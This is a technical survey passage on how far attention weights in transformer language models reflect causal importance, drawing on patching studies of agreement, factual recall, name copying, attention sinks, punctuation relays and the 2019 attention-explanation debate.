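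Two other studies found a relay in almost the same place. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched internal vectors in Gemma 2B, using sentences that begin like "The executive that embarrassed". Both "that" and the verb after it received information about the subject in the middle layers. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes in Pythia-70m, one directly from the subject to the final position and one with a stop at the token right after the subject. They found no other stops, even in 11-token prompts with relative clauses.

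A score based on attention from the final position can therefore credit "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" with information that came from "keys". This problem is milder than in Li's order example, because the subject still has about twice the preposition's effect in the agreement head of pythia-1b.

### What the important heads attend to

Attention is most informative in models with very few heads, where dilution can't occur. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, the model's only attention head learned to track subjects and verbs without any training signal for doing so. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) adds causal evidence from a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model chose the right verb number in over 99% of cases, with up to three distractors. In three of four training runs, blocking only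 the second-layer attention link from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. In the fourth, blocking that link was not enough because some of the information also travelled through the first layer. The sentences came from a fixed template designed to make the model fetch the number through attention, so results may be less clear on natural text.

In larger models, the head with the clearest attention pattern may not be the one that matters most. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that head 4 in layer 17 of Gemma 2B focuses on the subject noun, but head 7 in layer 13, whose attention was spread broadly over the context, had the largest effect on the verb. Someone choosing heads by how sensible their attention looks would have picked the weaker one. A third head, also in layer 17, worked against the correct verb.

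Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied the question more widely, in 29 languages and models from five families. In each prompt, they named a verb, asked for its present tense and ended with a pronoun and any part of the verb that comes before its ending. For each model and contrast, such as "I" against "she", they used patching to select the 20 heads with the largest effects. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, these heads gave the pronoun about 29% of their attention on average and 69% to words other than the pronoun and the named verb. In languages whose verbs don't change, the pronoun's share was 18%.

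Attention to the subject rises when the verb has to agree with it, but even heads chosen for their effect mostly attend elsewhere. The average covers 20 heads, so a few of them may still concentrate on the pronoun. The 69% of attention that goes elsewhere is spread over several words, so the pronoun could still rank first among single tokens in many of these heads.

Gidi and colleagues found that the heads important for agreement overlap substantially across languages that have it, and that the shared heads divide their attention in similar ways. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the same head was the most important for both English and Spanish. When they added the direction that marks a plural subject in English to this head's output, the model chose plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects. Heads found in one language are therefore good candidates to test in another language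 in the same model.

Comparing attention between paired prompts revealed the influence of "not", but it is less useful for finding agreement heads. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) intervened on attention heads and reported that they seemed largely unaffected by swapping the subject's number, and no single head stood out. Yao and colleagues found a leading head, probably because they swapped its whole output. A head can give the second position the same weight whether that position holds "key" or "keys", and the value vector then carries the number to the verb.

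## Names and the facts a model recalls about them

A name can determine a word much later in the text. It may select a fact the model learned in training, indicate whom a pronoun refers to, or be the exact string the answer has to repeat. In each row below, swapping one name changes the correct next word, even though the text after the name stays the same.

| Name | Shared continuation | Next word |
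|---|---|---|
| France / Japan | will host the summit, and the leaders will meet in the country's capital, | Paris / Tokyo |
| Anna / Paul | missed the train, so the meeting started without | her / him |
| Einstein / Newton | is the name on the badge. The visitor signed the register with the same name, | Einstein / Newton |

As with negation, cutting off the name makes the two versions of a row identical. The problem is worse for names because they have more alternatives. If 20 countries appear equally often before the first continuation, a model given only that continuation can produce the right capital at most 1 time in 20.

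Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used activation patching to find which position carries the difference between two prompts at each layer. The prompts were short, like "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", and some tested grammar instead of names, such as the past tense of a verb. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at "Japan" into the position of "France" made four models switch to the other answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the final position's vector did so in only about 2.4%. In late layers, copying the name's vector switched the answer in 2–4% of cases, and copying the final position's vector did so in 88–97%.

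Information about the kind of fact requested reaches the final position in an earlier layer than information about the name. Geva and colleagues had already observed this order, and Agarwal measured the gap. The table gives the first layer from which copying in another prompt's final-position vector changed the answer to match that prompt's kind of fact or name in more than 40% of cases.

| Model | Layers | Kind of fact | Name |
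|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of recall comes from two papers, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and the work by Geva and colleagues that introduced attention knockout. For "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle", it has three steps:

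1. The pieces of the name come together at its last token.
2. Early layers add facts about the Space Needle to the vector there.
3. Later attention carries the answer to the final position.

The first step has to end at the name's last token because of the causal mask. At "Space", the model has no access to the next word, which could be "Needle" or "Station". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the facts about the Space Needle gather at "le", the last token of "Needle".

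In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how a model joins the pieces of a word that takes up several tokens. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece attends more to the earlier pieces than a one-token word attends to the tokens before it, and in the following layers it attends to them less. To test whether the last piece then represents the whole word, they inserted its vector into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

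Some of these links are visible in a model's weights before it reads any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues analysed the first layer of GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) and found an attention head that links "Jackson" most strongly to a preceding "Peter", "Jesse" or "Michael".

Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict a token and the tokens before it from the vector at that token's position. In the early layers of two Llama models, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a name but not at other tokens. The researchers call this erasure, but Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that the model often keeps the information in another form, since it could still spell out most words from the last token's vector alone.

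For the second step, Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 facts. They ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the name's initial vectors. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its normal value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, so the MLPs seemed to supply the facts.

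Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what this vector contains. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words at a name's last token also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the updates of early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%.

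The vector at the name holds many facts, but only one is needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that in 68% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the update that attention made to the final position in at least one layer. In the name's own vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore selects the fact as well as moving it. The weight on "le" doesn't show which fact the head extracted, because the head could have the same weight there when it extracts "Seattle" in one prompt and the year of construction in another.

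Geva and colleagues measured a 60% drop when they blocked attention to the name, but part of that drop came from the attention sink. Many of their prompts began with the name, so they had also blocked attention to the first position. When they left that position unblocked, the drop was at most 40%.

### What later studies changed

The role of the early MLPs differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the original account, but in Qwen-based models early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the name's last token. The evidence for Qwen is somewhat mixed, because holding those attention layers at their noisy values hardly reduced the effect. To support their conclusion, the researchers needed a stronger intervention that removed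 the layers' updates completely.

Many facts also depend on more than a name and a question. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several right answers, and adding "In 2010" or "In 2020" at the start selects Real Madrid or Juventus. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied such prompts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They found that the year affects the answer in two ways. The name's last token attends to the year, and its vector then favours that year's club. The final position also attends to the year directly.

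The route through the name accounted for 64–75% of the two routes' combined effect for questions about which office a person held, but 20–46% for questions about sports teams. Attention to "Ronaldo" can therefore bring in information that came from "2010", much as attention to "capital" can bring in a negation.

Niwa and colleagues also tested which heads matter for reading the name. They chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the name's last token changed most when the question changed, relative to how much it changed when only the year changed. Removing what these heads copied from that token changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for random heads in the same layers, matched for contribution.

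Later studies also found a larger role for MLPs at the final position in the last step. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention mostly brought the subject itself, such as "China", to the final position. MLPs there then raised the scores of all three answers together, including those already listed. Niwa and colleagues found something similar on the direct route from the year. Giving the final position only the other year's signal recovered 37–49% of the difference between the two prompts, but almost none when they kept the MLPs there from responding.

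### Why a top-k list can drop half a name

"Michael Jackson became famous as a" should continue with "singer", and "Peter Jackson became famous as a" with "director". The prompts differ only in the first name, but according to the account above, the final position retrieves the relevant facts from "Jackson", the same token in both. A list of the most attended tokens can therefore include "Jackson" and omit the first name, which determines the answer.

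To test how the final position uses a name's tokens, Geva and colleagues let it read only one of them. In GPT-2, the probability of the answer usually stayed the same when this was the name's last token, and typically fell by 50–100% when it was an earlier one. The earlier tokens therefore have little direct effect on the answer, even though replacing them can change it completely.

Counting all reading positions, as H2O does, adds the attention that "Jackson" gives to "Michael". But this attention is concentrated in the first layers, and a sum over layers favours tokens that receive a little everywhere. Suppose that in a 32-layer model "Jackson" gives "Michael" a weight of 0.5 in the first two layers and 0.02 in the other 30. "Michael" then collects

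2 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.02 = 1.6

from this reader. A comma that receives 0.06 from one later position in every layer collects 1.92 and ranks higher.

A simple remedy is to extend each selected token to the whole name it belongs to before shortening the list. SnapKV's pooling approximates this. Extending the tokens also makes the list readable, since a reader can't recognize the Space Needle from "le" alone.

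Evicting the stored states of a name's earlier pieces is less risky than ignoring their tokens, at least for recall, because the last piece's state already contains the information needed. Eviction is riskier when the model has to copy the name. For more than a fifth of the words that Kaplan and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B could not reproduce the word from its last piece alone.

### Copying a name from the prompt

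When the answer is the name itself, the model could in principle copy it from the prompt in a single attention step. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which layers do this and whether the surrounding words contribute, in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They used Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and placed the names of 100 famous people in five prompts. Half the names had one token and half had two. One prompt states that someone is a friend and asks for the friend's name. Another lists an apple, a mouse, a person and a flute and asks which is the person. They counted an answer as exact if the name appeared in the next 12 tokens as written in the prompt, and counted other forms of the same name separately.

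One experiment tested which layers are sufficient by letting the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Windows in the first half of the model never produced the right person, but windows in the second half did, and the best 12-layer windows came close to full success. The useful layers formed two groups, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while layers around 24 were less useful.

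Blocking attention to the name in windows of eight layers gave matching results. It did little or no harm in the first half of the layers and the most harm just past the middle and at the end. Blocking around layer 24, however, caused almost no failures in four of the five prompts. A score that adds up attention over all 36 layers therefore gives half its weight to layers that do little to copy the name.

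The sufficiency result is limited because the test used only one-token names and excluded cases where the model already gave a wrong name or garbled text once the surrounding words could not attend to the name. Early layers also seem to help indirectly. Success generally rose when layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, even though that position held an unrelated token in those layers. Attention to a position can therefore prepare the model to read the name later without carrying the name itself.

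He and colleagues then blocked attention between the surrounding words and the name but let the final position attend to both. They set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so the other weights did not increase as they do in an ordinary knockout. Almost half the time, the model gave another form of the right name, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien" or "George" for "Orwell". These answers identified the person but did not reproduce the name as written in the prompt. The model can give such answers only because it has information about these people, so it might fail differently on invented names.

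In the friend and list prompts, many answers were wrong altogether. Asked for the person in a list that included Nobel, the model answered "Mouse". In these two prompts, the final position's attention to the name had also dropped sharply in late layers. Restoring that attention to its original values made the model name the right person in almost all cases. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers made exact copying much more frequent. The layer pairs 5–6, 12–13 and 19–20 all helped, and 5–6 worked best across the two prompts.

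The surrounding words mostly don't store the name. When the final position could read them but not the name, nearly all answers were wrong. Adding a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, produced substantially more right answers, while adding a wrong description or "a human" did not. He and colleagues conclude that closely associated descriptions can store the name. But the model may have guessed the name from the description, since Einstein is an obvious guess from "a physicist" but not from "a human" or a wrong description.

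A score that counts only attention from the final position would probably still rank the name high in these prompts, because that attention is necessary. It would miss the attention from the surrounding words to the name, which affects whether the answer is "Tolkien" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" and, in two prompts, how much the final position attends to the name. Adding attention from all positions doesn't solve this, because it raises the name's already high score and gives the surrounding words no credit for attending to it.

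### Competing names

Prompts often contain several names of the same type. In "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of France is", the answer is "Paris", although "Tokyo" is also a capital and is closer to the end of the prompt. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses prompts of this form, and Dangal and Shakya's retrieval test is similar, with four facts about invented names.

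To choose the right name, the model must track which name belongs to which fact. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way it can do this. In "Ann loves pie and Tim loves jam. Who loves jam?", the position of "jam" picks up a pointer to "Tim". When the question mentions jam, this pointer is copied to the last position, which follows it back to the name. Before the pointer arrives, a head that attends to names may attend to both "Ann" and "Tim", and a sum over layers would include that attention.

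Yan and Jia measured a case in which a model attends to competing names to avoid writing them. When the model is about to write the third city in China, "Beijing" and "Shanghai" are already on the list. From about layer 28, the information attention copied from these earlier answers lowered their scores, and the MLPs lowered them further. The earlier answers also strongly affect the next one. In the causal tracing test, adding noise to the earlier answers and then restoring a component's output raised the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55, a similar effect to when the noise was added to the country's name. A high attention score for "Beijing" would therefore correctly reflect its importance, but a reader could wrongly take it as support for "Beijing" as the answer.

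A model may also answer with a name it recalls from training instead of one in the prompt. If the prompt contains the claim that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital, the model may answer either London or Warsaw. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on such conflicts and found that they gave the recalled answer more often when the names of the country and the false capital were ones that occur frequently.

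*Deneb-Vritra* provides the closest causal evidence that a model can read a name without following it, although the names are labels such as "billing" and the model, Laya, is an encoder. Laya chooses between options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved every name to another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of cases. This fell to 16.2% when they blocked each option from reading its own name in layers 14–17 of 28.

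They also trained versions on examples with randomised names, so that only the descriptions were reliable. These versions followed the name in 11% and 16% of cases. When the researchers blocked them from reading the descriptions, the rate rose to 56–58%. The models were therefore still reading the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them.

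## Why attention weight and effect come apart

The mismatches described in the last three sections for negation, agreement and names have general causes. A position's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, what the head copies from that position, where that information originated, and what the rest of the model does with it.

### What a head copies

A head adds the weight times the value vector to the residual stream, so a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Value vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine these facts in one measure. If o is the head's output at reading position i, the contribution of position j is

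cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

An input position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector v relative to the output's length, and by the alignment between v and the output. Here v is the value vector after the head's output matrix has turned it into an update to the residual stream. Alignment is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The contributions at one reading position sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a contribution is negative when v's alignment with the output is negative.

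Suppose an attention head at the last token of "The keys to the cabinet" attends to only three positions, each with a value vector of two numbers.

| | start | cabinet | keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | .70 | .20 | .10 |
| Value vector | (.1, 0) | (−.5, .5) | (4, 1) |
| Weight × value | (.07, 0) | (−.10, .10) | (.40, .10) |
| Relative length | 0.24 | 1.68 | 9.80 |
| Alignment | .88 | −.29 | .97 |
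| Contribution | .15 | −.10 | .95 |

The head's output is the sum of the weighted values, (.37, .20), which has a length of about .42. "Keys" has the lowest attention weight but supplies 95% of the output. Multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value would also rank "keys" first, but it would give "cabinet" twice the score of the start token (.14 against .07) without showing that "cabinet" reduces the output.

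In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens other than the first. Weight times the value vector's length explained 58%, and weight times its alignment explained 83%. The direction of the value vectors therefore accounts for more of the gap between weight and contribution than their length does.

To test whether contributions identify important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked tokens to zero in every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would match the model's average uncertainty about the next token. If a ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the bottom tokens should barely change it. Ranking by contribution did best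 in both tests, on mathematics problems and on web text. Attention multiplied by length came next, and raw attention did worst. The advantage of contributions shrank when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers together instead of within each layer.

The test suits the measure because it removes exactly the vectors whose shares the formula calculates. It shows the effect of stored states, so a token that matters to the output can still rank low if its information has already moved to other positions.

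A token's contribution to the head's output can also differ from its contribution to the answer. In the example, suppose later layers use only the second number of the output to choose between "is" and "are". "Cabinet" and "keys" then matter equally, because each supplies .10 of it. This is a realistic worry because a single direction in the output of pythia-1b's agreement head carries nearly all of the head's effect on the verb.

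*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of attention weights and value vectors separately. Each prompt contained a rule, such as a requirement to cook vegan food, and a retrieved text that either fitted the rule or broke it, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. At an early point in the answer, the researchers took the attention output from the run with the fitting text and substituted it into the run with the conflicting text, which shifted the model's preference towards answers that followed the rule. Replacing only the value vectors produced 64.8–82.6% of this shift in four open models, while replacing only the attention weights produced 8.5–15.1%. The models had attended to the text in similar ways in both runs but copied different content from it.

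Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for the path from words like "Spain" to the final position. On that path, most of the effect of a negation came from changed attention weights. The difference makes sense because "Spain" is the same word in both of their prompts, whereas the recipe text differs.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight but contributes little to the attention output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention but supplied only 14% of the attention output, averaged over layers, heads and query positions. Based on these averages, deleting the first token's stored state would seem safe.

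In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless text with a fixed-size cache. They first kept only the most recent stored states, then tried reserving four of the cache's places for the first four tokens.

| Model | Perplexity with recent tokens only | Perplexity with first four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 9.59 |
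| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 |

The two Llama and MPT models became useless without their first tokens, while Pythia and Falcon became much worse but did not collapse.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. A sink's score makes up much of the denominator, so deleting it raises all the other weights. In the example above, deleting the start token raises the weights on "cabinet" and "keys" from .20 and .10 to .67 and .33. Their ratio stays the same, but the head's output grows from (.37, .20) to (1.00, .67), which is nearly three times as long. The start token contributed little to the output but kept it small. When many heads in many layers produce updates several times too large, later layers receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

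Replacing the tokens in the sink hardly affects perplexity, but removing their stored states is disastrous. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.40 with its original first four tokens and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. Evicting the first tokens' stored states raised it to 5,158. The status field in Li's order example showed the opposite pattern.

Models form sinks because a head often has nothing useful to copy, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require sinks. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' content at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave substantial attention to content tokens where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the model could not output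 their average at the trigger. At the other positions, it must therefore send almost all attention to a start token that has no content. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and position. Attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink.

The task is artificial, but trained models contain heads that behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. This also explains a finding discussed in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), that a model can depend on the start token even when many of the heads that attend to it can be removed with little effect. An idle head writes almost nothing while it attends to the start token, but if that token is removed, the head has to attend to other tokens and write something.

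The softmax may not fully explain the attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas the others have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. They argue that the sink cancels the combined contribution of many small weights on uninformative tokens. When they shrank the first token's value vector without changing the softmax, perplexity rose steadily. If the sink only absorbed unused attention, this should have done little harm. However, the first position can attend only to itself, so shrinking its value vector also changes its states in later layers, which may account for some of the harm.

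Deleting a sink does less harm when another sink can take over its attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that read both images and text, in which a few image tokens receive high attention. Removing these image sinks changed accuracy by at most three points in four models. The paper concludes that the image sinks had taken their attention from a sink in the text, so the remaining tokens probably did not have to absorb it. Gemma-4 was an exception because it uses the content of its image sinks.

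Sinks also matter less in some other designs. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main sinks causes only minor losses in models that generate text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three components. Each component is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. The position and importance of sinks therefore need to be measured in each model.

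Some developers now give heads another way to do nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, add a trained number b for each head to the denominator, as MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)), where s is the attention score before the softmax

The weights on actual tokens can then all be close to zero. Another approach multiplies a head's output by a gate that the model computes from the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The paper's own experiments did not reproduce this effect, but they used models with only about a million parameters.

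Gating makes sinks less of a problem for attention scores, but it adds another way for a token's weight to differ from its effect. A gated head can give a token a weight of .9 and still add almost nothing to the output because its gate is nearly closed. A score for a gated model should therefore multiply each weight by both the gate and the value vector.

### Tokens that summarise earlier text

A period or comma that receives high attention may be a sink, but it may also be a relay, like the punctuation marks in Li's order example.

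In an early demonstration, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to favour "excited" or "nervous". The researchers copied in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences, either at the phrases stating the preferences or only at the periods that ended them. They held the attention weights fixed, so any effect came from the content at those positions. They also inserted irrelevant text after each preference.

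| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of periods relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the periods mattered more than the phrases they summarised. Greater distance alone cannot explain this, because a period is only one token closer to the end than the phrase before it. The model seems to rely more on summaries when other text comes in between.

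Tigges and colleagues found similar evidence in real film reviews. They selected reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the direction that represents positive or negative sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, even though commas express no sentiment themselves.

*Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of highly attended tokens. In the early layers of three models, these tokens were often "the", periods or line breaks, and they spread their own attention more evenly over distant text than other tokens did. The researchers estimated the importance of each link between two positions by multiplying its attention weight by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight. Links from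 the context to the highly attended tokens, and from those tokens to the predictions, scored higher than other links. This suggests that the tokens gather information and pass it on, but a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change, so it is weaker evidence than patching.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping only the 256 most common types of token in the cache, along with the first four positions. If common tokens summarise the rest, the model should still perform well. Llama-3-8B scored 89.4 on trivia questions, against 90.3 with the full cache, although it may have known many of the answers from training. On questions about a single document, one score fell from 31.8 to 8.2. On a task of sorting questions into categories, the score fell from 73.5 to 5.0 because the method had discarded the category labels. Common tokens evidently hold some of the context, but the results do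 not support treating them as a general substitute for it.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence from a model that reads images and text. Some heads write a pointer needed for the answer at one token, and a group of 16 heads at a later colon fetches it. When the researchers stopped these 16 heads from reading the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

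Relaying can also spread a passage's influence over much of the prompt. In the experiment with recipes and rules, Jiang and colleagues looked for directions in the copied content that distinguished conflicting texts from supportive ones. Removing directions found in the retrieved text shifted the preference towards valid answers by 0.11 to 0.22 in log probability, while removing those found in the rest of the prompt shifted it by 0.63 to 0.95. The conflict came from the retrieved text, so tokens after that text had probably taken up much of the information.

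Models vary greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer logic questions, then zeroed the vectors either at periods and question marks or at all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of a Gemma model. Even GPT-2's result probably overstates the role of summaries, because a question such as "Is Harry round?" ends with its question mark, so that position has to be sufficient for the answer in late layers.

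An experimenter can tell whether a highly attended period is a sink, which only absorbs attention, or a relay, which passes on information from other words. The experimenter replaces the period's value vector with the one from an input that differs in a single feature, while holding the attention weights fixed. The output should change if the period relays that feature, but not if it is a sink. If the period is a relay, an explanation of the output should name the words it summarises instead of the period.

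### Layer depth

Once information has reached the final position, further attention to the tokens it came from may have little effect on the output. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this by replacing the states of earlier positions with random vectors, starting at a chosen layer. Across four models and four tasks, performance often dropped little or not at all when the replacement started in the top 30–50% of layers, but could fall to chance when it started in lower layers.

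In another test, they replaced the state of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with that of "France". The model still answered "Rome" when they did this in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when they did it in lower layers. Agarwal's patching of country names showed the same change with depth. Ben Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then mainly processes it at the current position.

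A score that counts all layers equally can therefore rank tokens wrongly. Suppose that a 30-layer model fetches the subject's number in four middle layers, where the final position gives "keys" a weight of .60. In the other 26 layers it gives "keys" .02. "Cabinet" receives .30 in each of the top ten layers and .05 in the rest. The sums are

keys: 4 × .60 + 26 × .02 = 2.92
cabinet: 10 × .30 + 20 × .05 = 4.00

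If attention in the top ten layers has no effect on the verb, the sums should exclude those layers. "Keys" then leads by 2.72 to 1.00.

Part of this error is certain for scores that count attention from many positions. In the last layer, attention from earlier positions has no effect on the next token, because no later layer can carry the information to the final position. In a 16-layer model, these weights make up about a sixteenth of a sum over all positions, heads and layers. Information that earlier positions gather in the other upper layers could still reach the final position, but only through later layers, where the model often makes little use of earlier positions' states, according to Ben Artzy and Schwartz's results.

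The upper layers can still matter, though, since He and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B relies partly on layers near its end to copy names.

### Compensation and opposing heads

Even when a head copies relevant content in a layer that matters, removing the head may barely change the output, because backup heads can compensate. Some heads also lower the score of the answer the model gives, and they may lower it less when the rest of the model raises it less.

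Suppose three heads all attend to "keys". Head A promotes the correct verb, head B is a backup, and head C suppresses the correct verb in proportion to how strongly earlier layers promote it. The table shows how much each head adds to the logit difference.

| | Normal run | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Head C | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Logit difference | 2.2 | 1.3 |

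Head A contributes 3.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.9. The other two heads make up the remaining 2.1, or 70%, which matches the earlier estimate for backup heads. Here the attention weight may be a fair guide, while the measured effect understates head A's contribution. Tigges and colleagues mention such self-repair as one possible reason why their account of sentiment did not explain all of the model's behaviour.

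Replacing an input token shows its importance even when heads compensate for one another. If "keys" is replaced with "key" and the model is run again, the input to all three heads changes, so the backup head cannot restore the plural.

A different problem arises when heads oppose each other. As with the late heads that undo a negation, a cumulative score ignores the sign of a head's effect, so it counts head C's attention to "keys" the same way as head A's. If the support and the opposition were equally strong, replacing "keys" would not change the output. The score would still rank "keys" high, and each head that read it would still have an effect of its own.

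Measuring the sign of a head's effect requires choosing an answer to measure it against. For example, an experimenter can take the dot product of what each head copies from a position and the direction that separates "is" from "are" in the model's output. This shows which word each head directly pushes the output toward, but it misses anything that later layers do with the copied content.

Positions can also compensate for one another. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how models combine the pieces of a long word at its last token. It copied vectors from a run where this failed into the middle pieces of a run where it worked. Replacing all the middle pieces at once did 1.4 times as much damage as the losses from replacing each one alone added together for four-token words, and 1.6 times as much for five-token words. When only one piece was faulty, the others partly made up for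 it. Testing relay positions one at a time therefore underestimates their combined importance.

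## Experiments on whether attention weight indicates causal importance

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Three papers from that year shaped the debate, and all three tested small text classifiers rather than models that generate text. Each classifier computed attention weights over the words or sentences of a text, then predicted a class from the weighted average of the word or sentence vectors.

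### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested models with a BiLSTM encoder, a pair of LSTMs that process the text in opposite directions. Each word's vector can therefore carry information about the whole text before it reaches the attention layer.

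Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On a set of film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, so the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds of pairs, against half by chance. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the τ with gradients was about 0.1. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately raised the τ with gradients to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the mismatch, because the attention weight on one word's position also covers information that the BiLSTM brings in from other words.

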